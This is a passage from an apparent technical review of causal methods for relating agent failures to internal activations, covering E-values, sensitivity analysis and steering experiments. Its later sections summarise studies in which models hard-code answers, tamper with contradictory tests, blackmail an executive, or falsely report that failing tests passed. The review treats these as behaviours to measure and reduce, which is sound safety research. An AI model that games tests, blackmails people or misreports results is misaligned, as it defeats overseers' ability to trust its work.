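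Measurement error can also make a control fail. Suppose, in the same example, that 10% of feature readings are wrong. Run 2's reading then helps identify which of run 1's readings are wrong. When run 1's reading is active, run 1 fails 58% of the time if run 2's reading is also active and 55% if it is not. When run 1's reading is inactive, the figures are 35% and 32%. A large study would detect this three-point gap even though there is still no confounding. Errors in measuring the outcome can also create false signals. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found that crude labels for correctness could create a probe signal that still appeared in tests of transfer to new data.

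The most serious weakness of controls taken from another run is that they miss confounding within a run. Suppose a tool times out at random in a fifth of runs. The feature is active in 80% of runs with a timeout and 20% of the others. Runs with a timeout fail 70% of the time and the others 20%, whether or not the feature is active. Failure is then about twice as common when the feature is active (45% versus 23%). The control ratio is exactly 1.0, because a timeout in run 1 is unrelated to anything in run 2. A bystander reading run 1 would see the timeout, so its feature could reveal the confounding that the control from run 2 misses.

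## Sensitivity analysis and E-values

Adjustment and negative controls can both leave some confounding in place. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong the remaining confounding would have to be to produce the observed association. The best-known version, the E-value, takes one line of arithmetic, but it is easy to misread on agent data because task difficulty affects outcomes more strongly than most confounders in medicine do.

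### Cornfield's argument about smoking

The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might make people both smoke and develop lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 with an argument restated in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026). If smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers but smoking is harmless, a hidden factor that explains the difference must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found such a factor.

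The hidden factor can explain the largest ratio of cancer rates when only people who carry it get cancer. Each group's cancer rate is then proportional to its share of carriers, so the ratio of the rates equals the ratio of the shares. Any cancer among non-carriers adds cases to both groups and pulls the ratio of the rates towards 1. Likewise, if an agent's runs fail twice as often when an internal feature is active, a single yes-or-no confounder can explain this only if it is at least twice as common in those runs as in runs where the feature is inactive.

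### The bounding factor

Cornfield's condition ignores how strongly the confounder affects the outcome. To include this, let a be the confounder's risk ratio with the feature: how many times as common the confounder is in runs where the feature is active as in runs where it is inactive. Let b be its risk ratio with failure, and let p be the share of runs with an inactive feature that have the confounder. If the feature has no effect, the observed risk ratio is

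(1 + (b − 1)·a·p) / (1 + (b − 1)·p).

This grows as p grows. But p cannot exceed 1/a, because a·p is the confounder's share among runs with an active feature and cannot exceed 1. Setting p to 1/a gives the largest possible ratio, the bounding factor:

B = (a·b) / (a + b − 1).

Ding and VanderWeele (2015) prove in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* that the same limit holds for a confounder with many levels, for several confounders together, and when the confounder changes the feature's effect. In general, a is the largest ratio for any level of the confounder, and b compares the levels with the highest and lowest failure rates. The true risk ratio is at least the observed one divided by B.

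This strengthens Cornfield's case. One early study found a risk ratio of 10.73 between smoking and lung cancer. Even a confounder with risk ratios of 10.73 for both smoking and lung cancer has a bounding factor of only 5.63, which leaves a true ratio of at least 1.91. If the confounder's two ratios were equal, each would have to reach 20.95 to explain the whole association.

The bound B is a worst case, and the actual bias depends on how common the confounder is. With a = 4 and b = 3.5, B is 2.15. But a tool failure with the same a and b that occurs in 8% of runs with an active feature and 2% of other runs creates a risk ratio of only 1.14.

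The "without assumptions" in the title refers to the confounder's structure. Ding and VanderWeele acknowledge that choosing values for a and b is itself an assumption. Without such a choice, the data barely constrain the true risk ratio. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) gives Arvid Sjölander's bounds, which use only the observed data. For failure rates of 60% and 30% in two groups of equal size, the true risk ratio could be anywhere between 0.46 and 5.33, so the feature could more than halve the failure rate or multiply it by more than five.

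### From the bounding factor to the E-value

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed reporting a single number in place of a table of a and b. The E-value is the ratio that a confounder would need with both the feature and the outcome if the two ratios were equal. Setting a = b = E and B equal to the observed risk ratio RR gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, or E² − 2·RR·E + RR = 0. The larger solution is

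E = RR + √(RR·(RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 2.0, the E-value is 3.41. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) lists E-values of 1.43 for a risk ratio of 1.1, 1.92 for 1.3 and 2.36 for 1.5.

A confounder can explain away an observed risk ratio with one of its ratios below the E-value if the other is high enough. For an observed risk ratio of 2.0, ratios of 3 and 4 also suffice. When the two ratios differ, the analyst should calculate the bounding factor B, because comparing each ratio with a threshold can mislead. Ding and VanderWeele give the example of an observed ratio of 3, whose E-value is 5.45. Ratios of 5.5 and 3.1 are insufficient because their bounding factor is only 2.24, even though one exceeds the E-value and the other exceeds Cornfield's minimum of 3.

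VanderWeele and Ding also recommend reporting an E-value for the confidence limit closer to 1. If the interval includes 1, that E-value is 1, because no confounding is needed to make the data compatible with no effect. In one of their examples, infants fed only formula died of respiratory infections 3.9 times as often as breastfed infants, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 8.7. The E-value is 7.3 for the estimate and 3.0 for the lower limit.

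For a protective association, the analyst first inverts the risk ratio. Breastfeeding has a risk ratio of 0.80 for childhood leukaemia (confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91, p < 0.001), which gives an E-value of 1.8 for the estimate and 1.4 for the interval limit closer to 1. A large sample can give a weak association a tiny p-value, but it cannot raise the E-value above what the size of the association allows. Agent studies with tens of thousands of runs will often find associations with tiny p-values and small E-values.

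Many studies fit logistic regressions, which report odds ratios. If fewer than about 15% of runs fail, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio and can be used directly in the E-value formula. For more common outcomes, VanderWeele and Ding first take the square root of the odds ratio, which approximates the risk ratio very well when the probabilities are between 0.2 and 0.8. Agent failures are usually common. In three collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, the failure rates were 83.3% (SWE-agent), 52.1% (SWE-rebench) and 58.2% (LiveClawBench).

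The earlier example of easy and hard tasks shows how much these choices matter. Across its 1,000 runs, the failure rate was 60% when the feature was active and 30% when it was inactive, even though the feature had no effect.

| Quantity in the formula | Value | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio for failure | 2.00 | 3.41 |
| Lower 95% limit of that ratio | 1.72 | 2.83 |
| Risk ratio for success, inverted | 1.75 | 2.90 |
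| Square root of the odds ratio | 1.87 | 3.15 |
| Odds ratio, wrongly treated as a risk ratio | 3.50 | 6.46 |

The confidence limit assumes one run per task. If tasks are run repeatedly, the interval must account for runs of the same task being similar, which can be done by resampling whole tasks. The difference between the first and third rows has no counterpart for rare diseases, where the large majority of people in every group are healthy and the ratio for staying healthy is always close to 1. Agent researchers should decide before the analysis whether the outcome is failure or success.

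### Task difficulty exceeds ordinary E-values

An E-value of 3.41 would reassure many medical readers. VanderWeele and Ding write that in biomedical and social research, twofold or threefold effects occur but are not particularly common, and that a variable with such effects on both treatment and outcome is rarer still. The E-value in the example is correct, but difficulty is that strong and explains the whole association. Hard tasks make up 80% of the runs with an active feature and 20% of the others, so a = 4. Agents fail 70% of hard tasks and 20% of easy ones, so b = 3.5.

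Failure rates on real tasks differ by similar amounts. LiveClawBench sorts its tasks into three levels of difficulty, and in Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' data the failure rates from easiest to hardest were 31.3%, 71.0% and 96.2%, a ratio of 3.07 between the hardest and easiest levels. With b = 3.07, difficulty could account for all of a risk ratio of 2.0 if a were about 3.9, meaning that the hardest tasks were about 3.9 times as common among runs with an active feature as among the others.

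That figure again assumes the most favourable case, in which the feature is active only on the hardest tasks. Suppose instead that 83% of the runs with an active feature were on the hardest level and 17% on the easiest, with the proportions reversed for the other runs. The failure rates would be 85% with the feature active and 42% without it, which also gives a risk ratio of 2.0. A feature that roughly tracks difficulty could easily be split this unevenly between the two levels.

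Three levels also understate how much tasks differ. If an agent always solves some tasks and always fails others, b is infinite and B equals a, which gives Cornfield's original condition. Impossible tasks then need to be only twice as common among runs with an active feature as among other runs to explain a risk ratio of 2.0. Bulut found something close to this for one small model, Gemma-4, whose outcomes on 16 held-out problems were ranked perfectly by properties of the question alone. For Ministral-3, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.73. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that a value of b that is plausible for one model may be far too low for another.

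How people and language models interpret an E-value also depends on the field. Xiang and colleagues gave four language models the results of published medical studies. One result was a risk ratio of 2.13 between smoking and a lung disease, with an E-value of 3.69. ChatGPT and Claude answered that unmeasured confounding was "unlikely" to explain the association, while DeepSeek and Gemini answered "possibly". For pooled agent runs, an E-value of 3.69 would not justify answering "unlikely".

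### AUROC has no E-value of its own

Most of the agent studies report AUROC, which describes how runs are ranked. The E-value formula instead requires a risk ratio, which compares failure rates on either side of a threshold. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that Cornfield-type analysis works best for binary outcomes on the risk-ratio scale. Converting an AUROC to a risk ratio requires assumptions about the distribution of scores, the threshold and the failure rate.

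If the scores of failed and successful runs follow normal distributions with equal variance, their means are √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC) standard deviations apart, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.849, the pooled score of Bulut's probe, gives a gap of 1.46 standard deviations. A threshold halfway between the means has 76.7% of failed runs above it and 76.7% of successful runs below it. If half of all runs fail, the failure rate is 76.7% above the threshold and 23.3% below it. The risk ratio is therefore 3.3, and the E-value is 6.0.

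The probe was at chance among solutions to the same problem, so the association behind the E-value of 6.0 comes from differences between problems. By medical standards, an E-value that large would be strong evidence against confounding. Bulut does not report an E-value, and this one is a conversion made here for illustration.

The conversion is also unstable. Keeping the AUROC and the threshold fixed and changing only the overall failure rate gives the following values.

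| Overall failure rate | Failed, above threshold | Failed, below threshold | Risk ratio | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.8% | 3.3% | 8.2 | 15.9 |
| 30% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 5.1 | 9.7 |
| 50% | 76.7% | 23.3% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 83.3% | 94.3% | 60.2% | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The last row uses the failure rate of the SWE-agent runs. A probe with the same ranking ability gets an E-value six times as high on a benchmark where the agent rarely fails. The E-value also depends on the threshold. When half of the runs fail, it is 9.8 with the threshold at the mean score of the successful runs and 4.4 with the threshold at the mean score of the failed runs.

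A researcher who wants an E-value should instead fix a threshold in advance, calculate the risk ratio directly from the runs, and compare runs of the same task. The results will usually be modest. In the SWE-agent collection, a transcript predictor had a within-task AUROC of 0.60 at turn 10. Under the assumptions above and a 50% failure rate, that corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.33 and an E-value of 2.0.

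### E-values for the behaviour of language models

Lehmann and colleagues calculated E-values in their study of how language models compare quantities such as the lengths of two rivers. They had already used balancing to control for the four cues they measured, so the E-values concern unmeasured confounders. The highest was 3.28, for the effect of mention order on Qwen3-1.7B. Popularity and word association had E-values of about 1.1 to 1.6. For the larger models, the link between having the right numbers and giving the right answer had an E-value above 2, which they describe as comparatively strong causal robustness.

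The order effect hardly needed an E-value. Lehmann and colleagues asked every question in both orders, which makes this part of the study effectively an experiment. Both orders involve the same pairs of items, so no property of a pair can confound the comparison.

Confounding is a more serious possibility for the models' own numbers, and one possible confounder is the size of the gap between the two items. When one river is ten times as long as the other, even rough numerical estimates will rank them correctly, and the direct question is also easier. The researchers deliberately included both near ties and clear-cut pairs, but the gap was not one of the four cues they balanced. It is quite possible that a wide gap has an association of a little over twofold with each of the two measures of correctness. The gap plays the same role here as task difficulty does in agent studies.

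They also warn against comparing risk ratios across models, and the warning also applies to E-values. If a cue raises accuracy from 20% to 40%, the risk ratio is 2.0 and the E-value is 3.41. If it raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, the same 20-point gain gives a risk ratio of 1.33 and an E-value of 2.0.

No study appears to have calculated an E-value for a feature read from a model's activations, and the examples above suggest that such an E-value would be misleading for pooled runs.

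### Criticism and reply

*Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* (Ioannidis, Tan and Blum, 2019) objects that calculating E-values automatically may give researchers an excuse not to think seriously about confounding. It favors sensitivity analyses based on careful assumptions, including how common and how strong known confounders are. Other critics add that the E-value is merely the risk ratio on another scale, so two studies with the same ratio get the same E-value even if one adjusted for every important confounder and the other for none.

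VanderWeele and Ding accept the last point, writing that an E-value of 2.5 is stronger evidence in a study that has adjusted for education, income, occupation and wealth than in one that recorded only whether people went to college. In the first study, any remaining confounder must act through paths that those four variables do not cover. Likewise, for agents, an E-value calculated within tasks, after adjustment for elapsed tokens and earlier tool errors, is stronger evidence than the same E-value from pooled runs.

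Many weak confounders can also bias an estimate as much as one strong one. A confounder with ratios of 1.5 for both feature and outcome has a bounding factor of only 1.125. But six independent confounders of that strength, whose effects on failure multiply, can together produce a ratio of 1.125⁶, or 2.03. In a coding benchmark, six such confounders could plausibly be language, repository size, the wording of the request, file lengths, missing tests and slow tools.

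Some researchers have treated low E-values as proof of causation. *Geospatiotemporal and Causal Inferential Study of European Epidemiological Patterns*, which links cannabis use to birth defects, states that E-values above 1.25 are usually interpreted as implying causality. An E-value of 1.25 corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.04. VanderWeele and Ding deliberately proposed no cut-off.

Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, examined how researchers used E-values in papers published up to the end of 2018. Of 87 articles with E-values, only 34 named a specific confounder omitted from the analysis, and 33 gave E-values for the estimate alone. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, concede that these are real misuses. They also note that 52 of the 69 papers without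 E-values in a comparison group from the same journals did not discuss unmeasured confounding.

Their reply says researchers should report an E-value for the confidence interval as well as the estimate, name the likely confounders, and compare the E-value with the known strength of such variables. They say the method helps most when there is one known unmeasured confounder, or when the study has adjusted for all the known ones and only an unknown one could remain. When several important confounders are unmeasured, even a large E-value offers little evidence of causation. This limit applies to pooled agent studies that record neither difficulty nor tool errors.

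None of this protects against biases other than confounding. In the earlier example of a feature that fires at random in 2% of turns, scoring it as "ever active" over the whole run gave a risk ratio of about 2.5, because failed runs lasted longer. That risk ratio has an E-value of 4.4, even though the feature is noise.

### Benchmarking against measured variables

VanderWeele and Mathur suggest judging whether an E-value is large by reporting how strongly each measured variable is associated with the outcome and, where possible, with the exposure. VanderWeele and Ding also suggest calculating what the E-value would be for each measured variable if the study had omitted it. Agent researchers can do this for elapsed length, difficulty and earlier tool errors.

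The benchmark depends on how researchers group a variable. VanderWeele and Mathur mention splitting a continuous variable at its median, but b in the bounding factor compares the most extreme levels. If a researcher merged the two harder levels of LiveClawBench, the ratio with the easiest level would fall from 3.07 to between 2.3 and 3.07, depending on how many runs each level contributes. The benchmark would then understate the strength of difficulty.

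Measurement error creates a worse problem. In the earlier example, where one in five difficulty labels was wrong, adjusting for the label left a false risk ratio of 1.65, whose E-value is 2.69. The "hard" label applies to 68% of runs with an active feature and 32% of the others, a ratio of 2.1. Tasks labelled hard fail 60% of the time and tasks labelled easy 30%, a ratio of 2.0. Both ratios are below the E-value, so an analyst might conclude that a hidden confounder would have to be stronger than difficulty itself to explain the result, which sounds implausible.

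The hidden confounder in this example is the task's actual difficulty. Among runs on tasks labelled easy, 50% of those with an active feature are on tasks that are actually hard, compared with 6% of the rest, so actual difficulty is still associated with the feature by a ratio of 8.5. A noisy measure of difficulty is therefore a poor benchmark for the difficulty it fails to capture. Failure rates from many other runs of the same task would be a better one.

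### Robustness values

Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett published an alternative in 2020 that uses shares of variance in a linear regression. It suits probe scores because it needs no threshold. Let R²_F be the share of the feature's remaining variance that a hidden confounder explains, after adjustment for the measured variables. Let R²_Y be the share of the outcome's remaining variance that it explains, after adjustment for the feature as well. Let q be the share of the outcome's remaining variance that the feature itself explains, and f² = q/(1 − q). The confounder can reduce the feature's coefficient to zero if

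R²_Y · R²_F / (1 − R²_F) ≥ f².

The robustness value is the share at which a confounder equally strong on both sides just meets this condition:

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

In the easy-and-hard example, the feature explains 9.1% of the variance in failure, so f² is 0.10 and the robustness value is 27%. Difficulty explains 36% of the feature's variance and 17.8% of the outcome's remaining variance. The left side of the condition is therefore 0.178 × 0.36/0.64 = 0.10, which is exactly enough to explain the feature's entire association with failure. Because one share is above 27% and the other is well below it, the analyst should check the condition itself as well as the robustness value.

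The condition also shows why features that nearly encode length are risky. If length explained 90% of a feature's variance, length would need to explain only 1.1% of the outcome's remaining variance to account for the same association.

Inoue and colleagues studied low income and later death in 1,461 American adults and found a risk ratio of 1.27, with an E-value of 1.86. In a linear regression, the robustness value was 7.6% for the estimate and 2.7% for the confidence limit nearer the null. A confounder that explained all the remaining variance in death would need to explain 0.62% of the remaining variance in income to reduce the estimate to zero. To benchmark the result, they used sex as a comparison and found that the estimate held up against a confounder three times as strong as sex.

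How hard this test is depends on the variable chosen as the benchmark. The participants were 25 to 74 years old when the study began, and age surely predicts death better than sex does, so using the same multiple of age would have been a harder test. An agent study could likewise report that its result survives a confounder three times as strong as the turn count, but this means little if task difficulty is ten times as strong as the turn count. Researchers should report the comparison for every measured variable, including the strongest.

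### Rosenbaum bounds

Paul Rosenbaum's method applies to matched pairs. In an agent study, a pair could be two runs of the same task with similar elapsed length and tool errors, with the feature active in only one. If matching has removed all confounding, each run is equally likely to be the one with the active feature. Rosenbaum's method relaxes this assumption by allowing a hidden variable to make one run's odds of having the active feature up to Γ (gamma) times the other's.

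Only pairs with one failure and one success affect the test. If the feature has no effect, the probability that the failed run is the one with the active feature is at most Γ/(1 + Γ). Suppose the failed run has the active feature in 67 of 100 such pairs. With Γ = 1, the chance of 67 or more is about 0.0005. It can reach about 0.05 with Γ = 1.4 and 0.09 with Γ = 1.5. The researcher would report that the result withstands hidden confounding up to about Γ = 1.4.

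The bound places no limit on how well the hidden variable predicts failure, which makes it stricter than an E-value and more realistic for agents, whose outcomes can depend almost entirely on a single event. It is also easy to benchmark, because the researcher only has to estimate how much each measured variable changes the odds that the feature is active. In the earlier example of random tool timeouts, the feature was active in 80% of runs with a timeout and 20% of runs without one. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, a ratio of 16, so an unrecorded timeout could easily overturn a result that withstands only Γ = 1.4.

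None of the agent studies described here has used robustness values or Rosenbaum bounds on activations. Rosenbaum bounds would discard tasks where all runs have the same outcome or the same feature value, as other within-task comparisons do. With either method, researchers would at least have to state how strong the remaining confounding must be to explain away the association, relative to variables they have measured. Neither method can show which way an association runs, because a feature that only responds to an early mistake can pass either test if the mistake is not recorded and its assumed strength is set too low.

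## Experiments that change the internal feature

Suppressing a feature can reveal that it only responds to an early mistake, because the mistake remains and the run still fails. Experiments also control for task difficulty and prior trajectory length without measuring either, because the researcher decides which runs get a high value of the feature.

### Assigning the feature's value

The strength of a feature is the projection p of the activation h on a direction v of length 1. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to change it. Addition replaces h with h + s·v, so p becomes p + s. Capping lowers p to a threshold τ only when p exceeds τ. Ablation, another common method, subtracts the feature's whole contribution.

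A steering experiment controls for task difficulty by running every task both with and without the added vector, so hard tasks are equally common in both conditions. If the researcher copies an unfinished run at turn 10 and steers only some of the copies, the steered and unsteered runs also have the same length and earlier tool errors when steering begins.

In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, switching the feature on in a random half and off in the rest would give a failure rate of 45% in both halves. This would show that the feature did not cause the risk ratio of 2.0.

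With addition, p is still higher on hard tasks in both arms, but the dose s no longer depends on difficulty. Capping, by contrast, changes nothing in a run where p stays low and changes the most where p is high. A capping experiment is therefore a fair test of capping as a policy, but it does not measure the effect of a fixed change in the feature.

An experiment that changes an internal feature shows only what that edit did. The vector used may have side effects, its strength may exceed anything the model produces by itself, and it may affect the outcome by making the run longer or changing which tools the agent uses.

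### The "desperate" vector

Reward hacking means satisfying a test or score without doing the intended task, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) links it to a feature for desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and used the activation pattern characteristic of each emotion as that emotion's vector.

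In a coding task with an impossible time limit, the "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt and rose after each failure. It spiked when the model considered cheating and fell once the cheating solution passed the tests. Because failures accumulate over a run, any feature that rises with the turn number would show a similar increase before a late hack. The vector also became active late in another coding session, when the token budget was running low. Observation alone therefore cannot show whether the vector tracks desperation or how far the run has progressed.

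The steering experiment used a set of similar coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. Adding the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking, and adding a "calm" vector reduced it. These opposite effects are evidence against general disruption as the explanation, because disruption from an added vector would probably change hacking in the same direction in both cases.

Anthropic plots hacking against steering strength but does not discuss run length. Steering toward calm could reduce hacking simply by making the model try more honest solutions first. The choice of steering strength also matters. In a separate test of whether the model would blackmail an executive, moderate steering toward "anger" increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model exposed the executive's secret to the whole company instead of using it as leverage.

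### The "going badly" direction

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied a related feature and published doses, rates and control vectors. They had models write 1,774 short passages about 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or merging code. The feature's direction is the difference between the average activations for tasks going badly and for tasks going well. None of the passages involved cheating.

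They first checked that the direction did not just respond to large numbers. After a message saying that a fix had failed for the Nth time and that the test run took M seconds, the projection onto the direction rose with N, up to about ten failures, but not with M. This check cannot rule out length as an explanation in real runs, where more failures also mean more turns.

The main evaluation used coding tasks whose tests contradict each other, so an agent can pass only by tampering with the tests. In Qwen3.6-27B, the projection rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's size over the ten turns before the first tampering. In runs without tampering, which were aligned at the median turn of first tampering, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. The size of the rise separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.77. Aligning by turn removes much of the effect of elapsed length, but the first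 tampering occurred at different turns in different runs.

The experiment added or subtracted the direction at layer 51 whenever the model was writing. On a task where unsteered runs cheated 97% of the time, subtracting the direction at a strength of 12.5% of the activation's size reduced cheating to 83%. Strengths of 25%, 37.5% and 50% reduced it to 39%, 10% and 0%, respectively. On another task, adding the direction at 12.5% and 25% raised cheating from 41% to 75% and 87%, respectively. The table compares directions subtracted at 25% strength on the first task.

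| Direction subtracted | Runs that cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random | Unchanged |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task is going badly | 39% |

Subtracting the nostalgia direction prevented some cheating, even though nostalgia has no obvious connection with failing tests. This is a stricter control than the random vector, and it suggests that about 14 of the 58 points gained with the "going badly" direction might come from subtracting any emotional direction. The other 44 points are still a large effect, and difficulty cannot explain them because every run used the same task.

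Trajectory length was free to vary. Unsteered runs first tampered with a test at a median of turn 45, while the runs that still cheated at the 25% steering dose did so at a median of turn 62. The steered runs that did not cheat kept submitting honest fixes until they reached the submission limit, so some might have cheated if the limit had been higher.

The 39% figure depends on where the runs had to stop. As a rough calculation, if the chance of a first hack were the same at every turn, which it probably isn't, the fall from 97% to 39% would mean that steering cut this chance to about a seventh. The agent would then cheat in 63% of steered runs if they were twice as long, and in 92% if they were five times as long.

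At the 50% dose, cheating disappeared because the agent misjudged the test results. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the failing test had passed. It still solved a solvable version of the task in all 20 runs, but that check could not reveal the problem, because believing that a test has passed does no harm when the test really has passed. At the 25% dose, the agent still recognised the contradiction in the tests, and its scores on four general benchmarks changed by less than two points.

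### What random directions can do

The same method gave a less specific result in GPT-OSS-20B. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues gave this model a programming problem with an honest solution and a forbidden function that returned the answer. The model used the function in 18.7% of unsteered runs and in 4.0% of runs in which they subtracted the "going badly" direction at a dose of 10%.

The researchers had preregistered two random directions as controls. One left cheating at 18.7%. The other reduced it to 0.7%, further than the "going badly" direction did, while tripling the length of the output and raising honest solutions to 60%. The model seems to have reasoned for longer and solved the problem without needing to cheat. Under their own rule, the researchers concluded that the reduction in cheating was not specific to the "going badly" direction.

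That direction also changed the length of the model's reasoning. On an instruction-following test, the model without steering failed to finish reasoning within 32,000 tokens on 84 of 541 prompts. Subtracting the direction at 10% reduced that number to 22, and adding it at 5% raised it to 147. Two random directions with such different effects are also too few to show what a typical random direction does.

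In Gemma-4-31B, subtracting 12% lowered tampering with contradictory tests from 42% to 20%, while random directions had no significant effect. On a business task where the instructions did not clearly forbid opening a competitor's file, neither the "going badly" direction nor desperation had a detectable effect.

Comparison with random directions can also show that a good predictor gives no control over behavior. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), activations near the end of the reasoning predicted how concentrated the model's choice of action was, with a rank correlation of 0.771, compared with 0.644 for a baseline that used the length. But adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random direction of equal size. Replacing the whole state over the last 12 reasoning tokens redirected the choice in 20.8%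 of cases, so the activations there do affect it.

### Doses outside the natural range

Before a hack, the "going badly" feature naturally rose by 2.3% of the activation's size, about a tenth of the main steering dose. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues therefore conclude that natural variation in this direction probably explains only part of the hacking. On the task where adding 12.5% raised cheating by 34 points, adding 2.3% would raise it by about six points if the effect were proportional. This estimate could be too low because they steered only one layer, while the natural state may involve several.

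Experiments often change features by large amounts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) cites experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15, and finds that many kinds of intervention move activations outside their natural distribution. This shift can be harmless, but it can also trigger computations that the model would not otherwise perform.

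In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether steering that works reproduces an internal state the model reaches naturally. They built steering vectors from correct examples for one language task on a Qwen model and one on a Llama model. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the median natural change in activation between a prompt with scrambled examples and one with correct examples. Shrinking the vectors to the size of that natural change left little effect. Copying in the activation from the correct prompt at the steered layer also had little effect.

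Another of their experiments shows that an edit can work at a more natural scale. They trained models to write down the running state of a simple system after each move, then changed the internal value of one written state without changing the text. The models applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases for one system and 91% for another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. This edit identifies a quantity that the model uses, whereas a large steering vector that changes behaviour may push the output in the desired direction through some other mechanism.

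Capping a feature at a threshold within its natural range reduces the problem because the cap never pushes the feature to an unnatural value, though the capped value can still form an unusual combination with other features. Meek and colleagues capped a reward-hacking direction in Qwen3.5-27B, whose coding runs lasted up to 120 turns. Hacking fell from 27% to 3% or less, with no significant change in how often the model solved the original, solvable problems. Adding the direction while the model wrote short stories made the protagonists lie more often, so the direction was not specific to coding.

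### A near-perfect correlate that failed the test

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, examined a much simpler case, a single-step task for the language model GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Tom and Ann went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to" with the right name, and it succeeded on 239 of 300 prompts. Feature 17,491, which automatic labels connect with cryptographic keys, was the most strongly linked to failure of 24,576 sparse autoencoder features. Its average activation was 56 times higher on failed prompts.

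The feature was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". GPT-2 small failed 42 of those 45 prompts (93.3%) and 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). The risk ratio is 12.5 and the E-value is 24.5, which is higher than the E-value for the early study of smoking and lung cancer. Adjusting for the word would be impossible because almost no prompts have only the word or only the active feature.

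If the feature caused the failures, removing it should have raised accuracy on the 45 prompts towards the 92.5% measured on the others. Moghadasi and Ghaderi subtracted the feature's contribution at every token, and accuracy went from 6.7% to 4.4%. That is a drop from three correct answers to two, which is too small to mean anything. But the 95% interval around 2 of 45 ends at about 15%, so the lack of a rise is evidence against the feature causing the failures.

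The result rules out the simplest causal account. The feature may be a by-product of reading the word "keys". The cause could also be spread over several features that become active together, or act at an earlier layer. When the analysis was repeated with five random samples of prompts, the failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one sample. If several features are interchangeable, ablating one of them is a weak test of the whole group.

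### Neurons that predict tool misuse

Predictive accuracy also did not match control over behavior in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines needless tool calls, missing calls and calls with wrong arguments in six models. For the four Qwen models, probes read at the end of the prompt detected needless and missing calls with AUROCs of 0.98 to 1.00. These scores don't measure whether the probes can distinguish failed from successful runs of the same prompt, because the researchers kept only prompts where all eight attempts failed or all eight succeeded.

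Steering the neurons with the largest weights in the probe did no better than the controls (p = 0.238). The researchers then built directions from the neurons that contributed most to the activations, comparing correct with failed responses. As a control, they built a direction in the same way from the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer. The table shows how often the models called a tool when none was available and how often they made a required call.

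| Model | Needless calls, unsteered | Needless calls, chosen neurons | Needless calls, random neurons | Required calls, unsteered | Required calls, chosen neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.4% | 1.1% | 8.0% | 86.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.4% | 11.4% | 58.0% | 75.6% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.1% | 1.1% | 8.0% | 95.6% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.0% | 2.3% | 23.9% | 76.7% | 58.1% |

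Which neurons are chosen clearly matters, but randomly chosen neurons also had a sizeable effect in the largest model. Ke and colleagues note that such neurons can still carry part of the contrast between correct and failed responses, so this control is not a true null. The chosen directions also suppressed legitimate tool calls, so they affect the general tendency to use tools.

They reduced this side effect by steering only when a probe predicted a mistake. Across all six models, needless calls (including calls made when the only available tool was unsuitable) fell from 13.1% to 2.6% on average, and required calls rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. For Qwen3-4B, needless calls fell from 27.1% to 3.4%, whereas steering the same number of randomly chosen prompts reduced them only to 24.3%. A probe can therefore help decide when to intervene even if the neurons it reads are not the right ones to change.

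The length of the rest of the run can hardly explain these effects, because the researchers steered only the last token of the prompt and the first five tokens of the response, and the outcome was a decision to call a tool, not the end of a long run. Probes also detected wrong arguments in tool calls, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90, but steering neither raised nor lowered how often they occurred.

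### Restarting with the same total budget

Researchers who start an experiment partway through a run have to account for the token budget. Suppose a researcher cuts off a solution at various points and gives the model another 1,024 tokens to continue from each one. Later cuts leave less work to do, so success rises with the position of the cut even if the model never had a decisive insight. A feature that became active around where success rose would look like the cause of the improvement.

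Bulut tested for this with a comparison that changes the available text instead of a feature. In the mathematics experiments described earlier, he cut each model's solution after t tokens, sampled at least four continuations, and compared their success rate with that of fresh attempts given the same total:

advantage(t) = success after t tokens + 1,024 more − success from scratch with t + 1,024 tokens.

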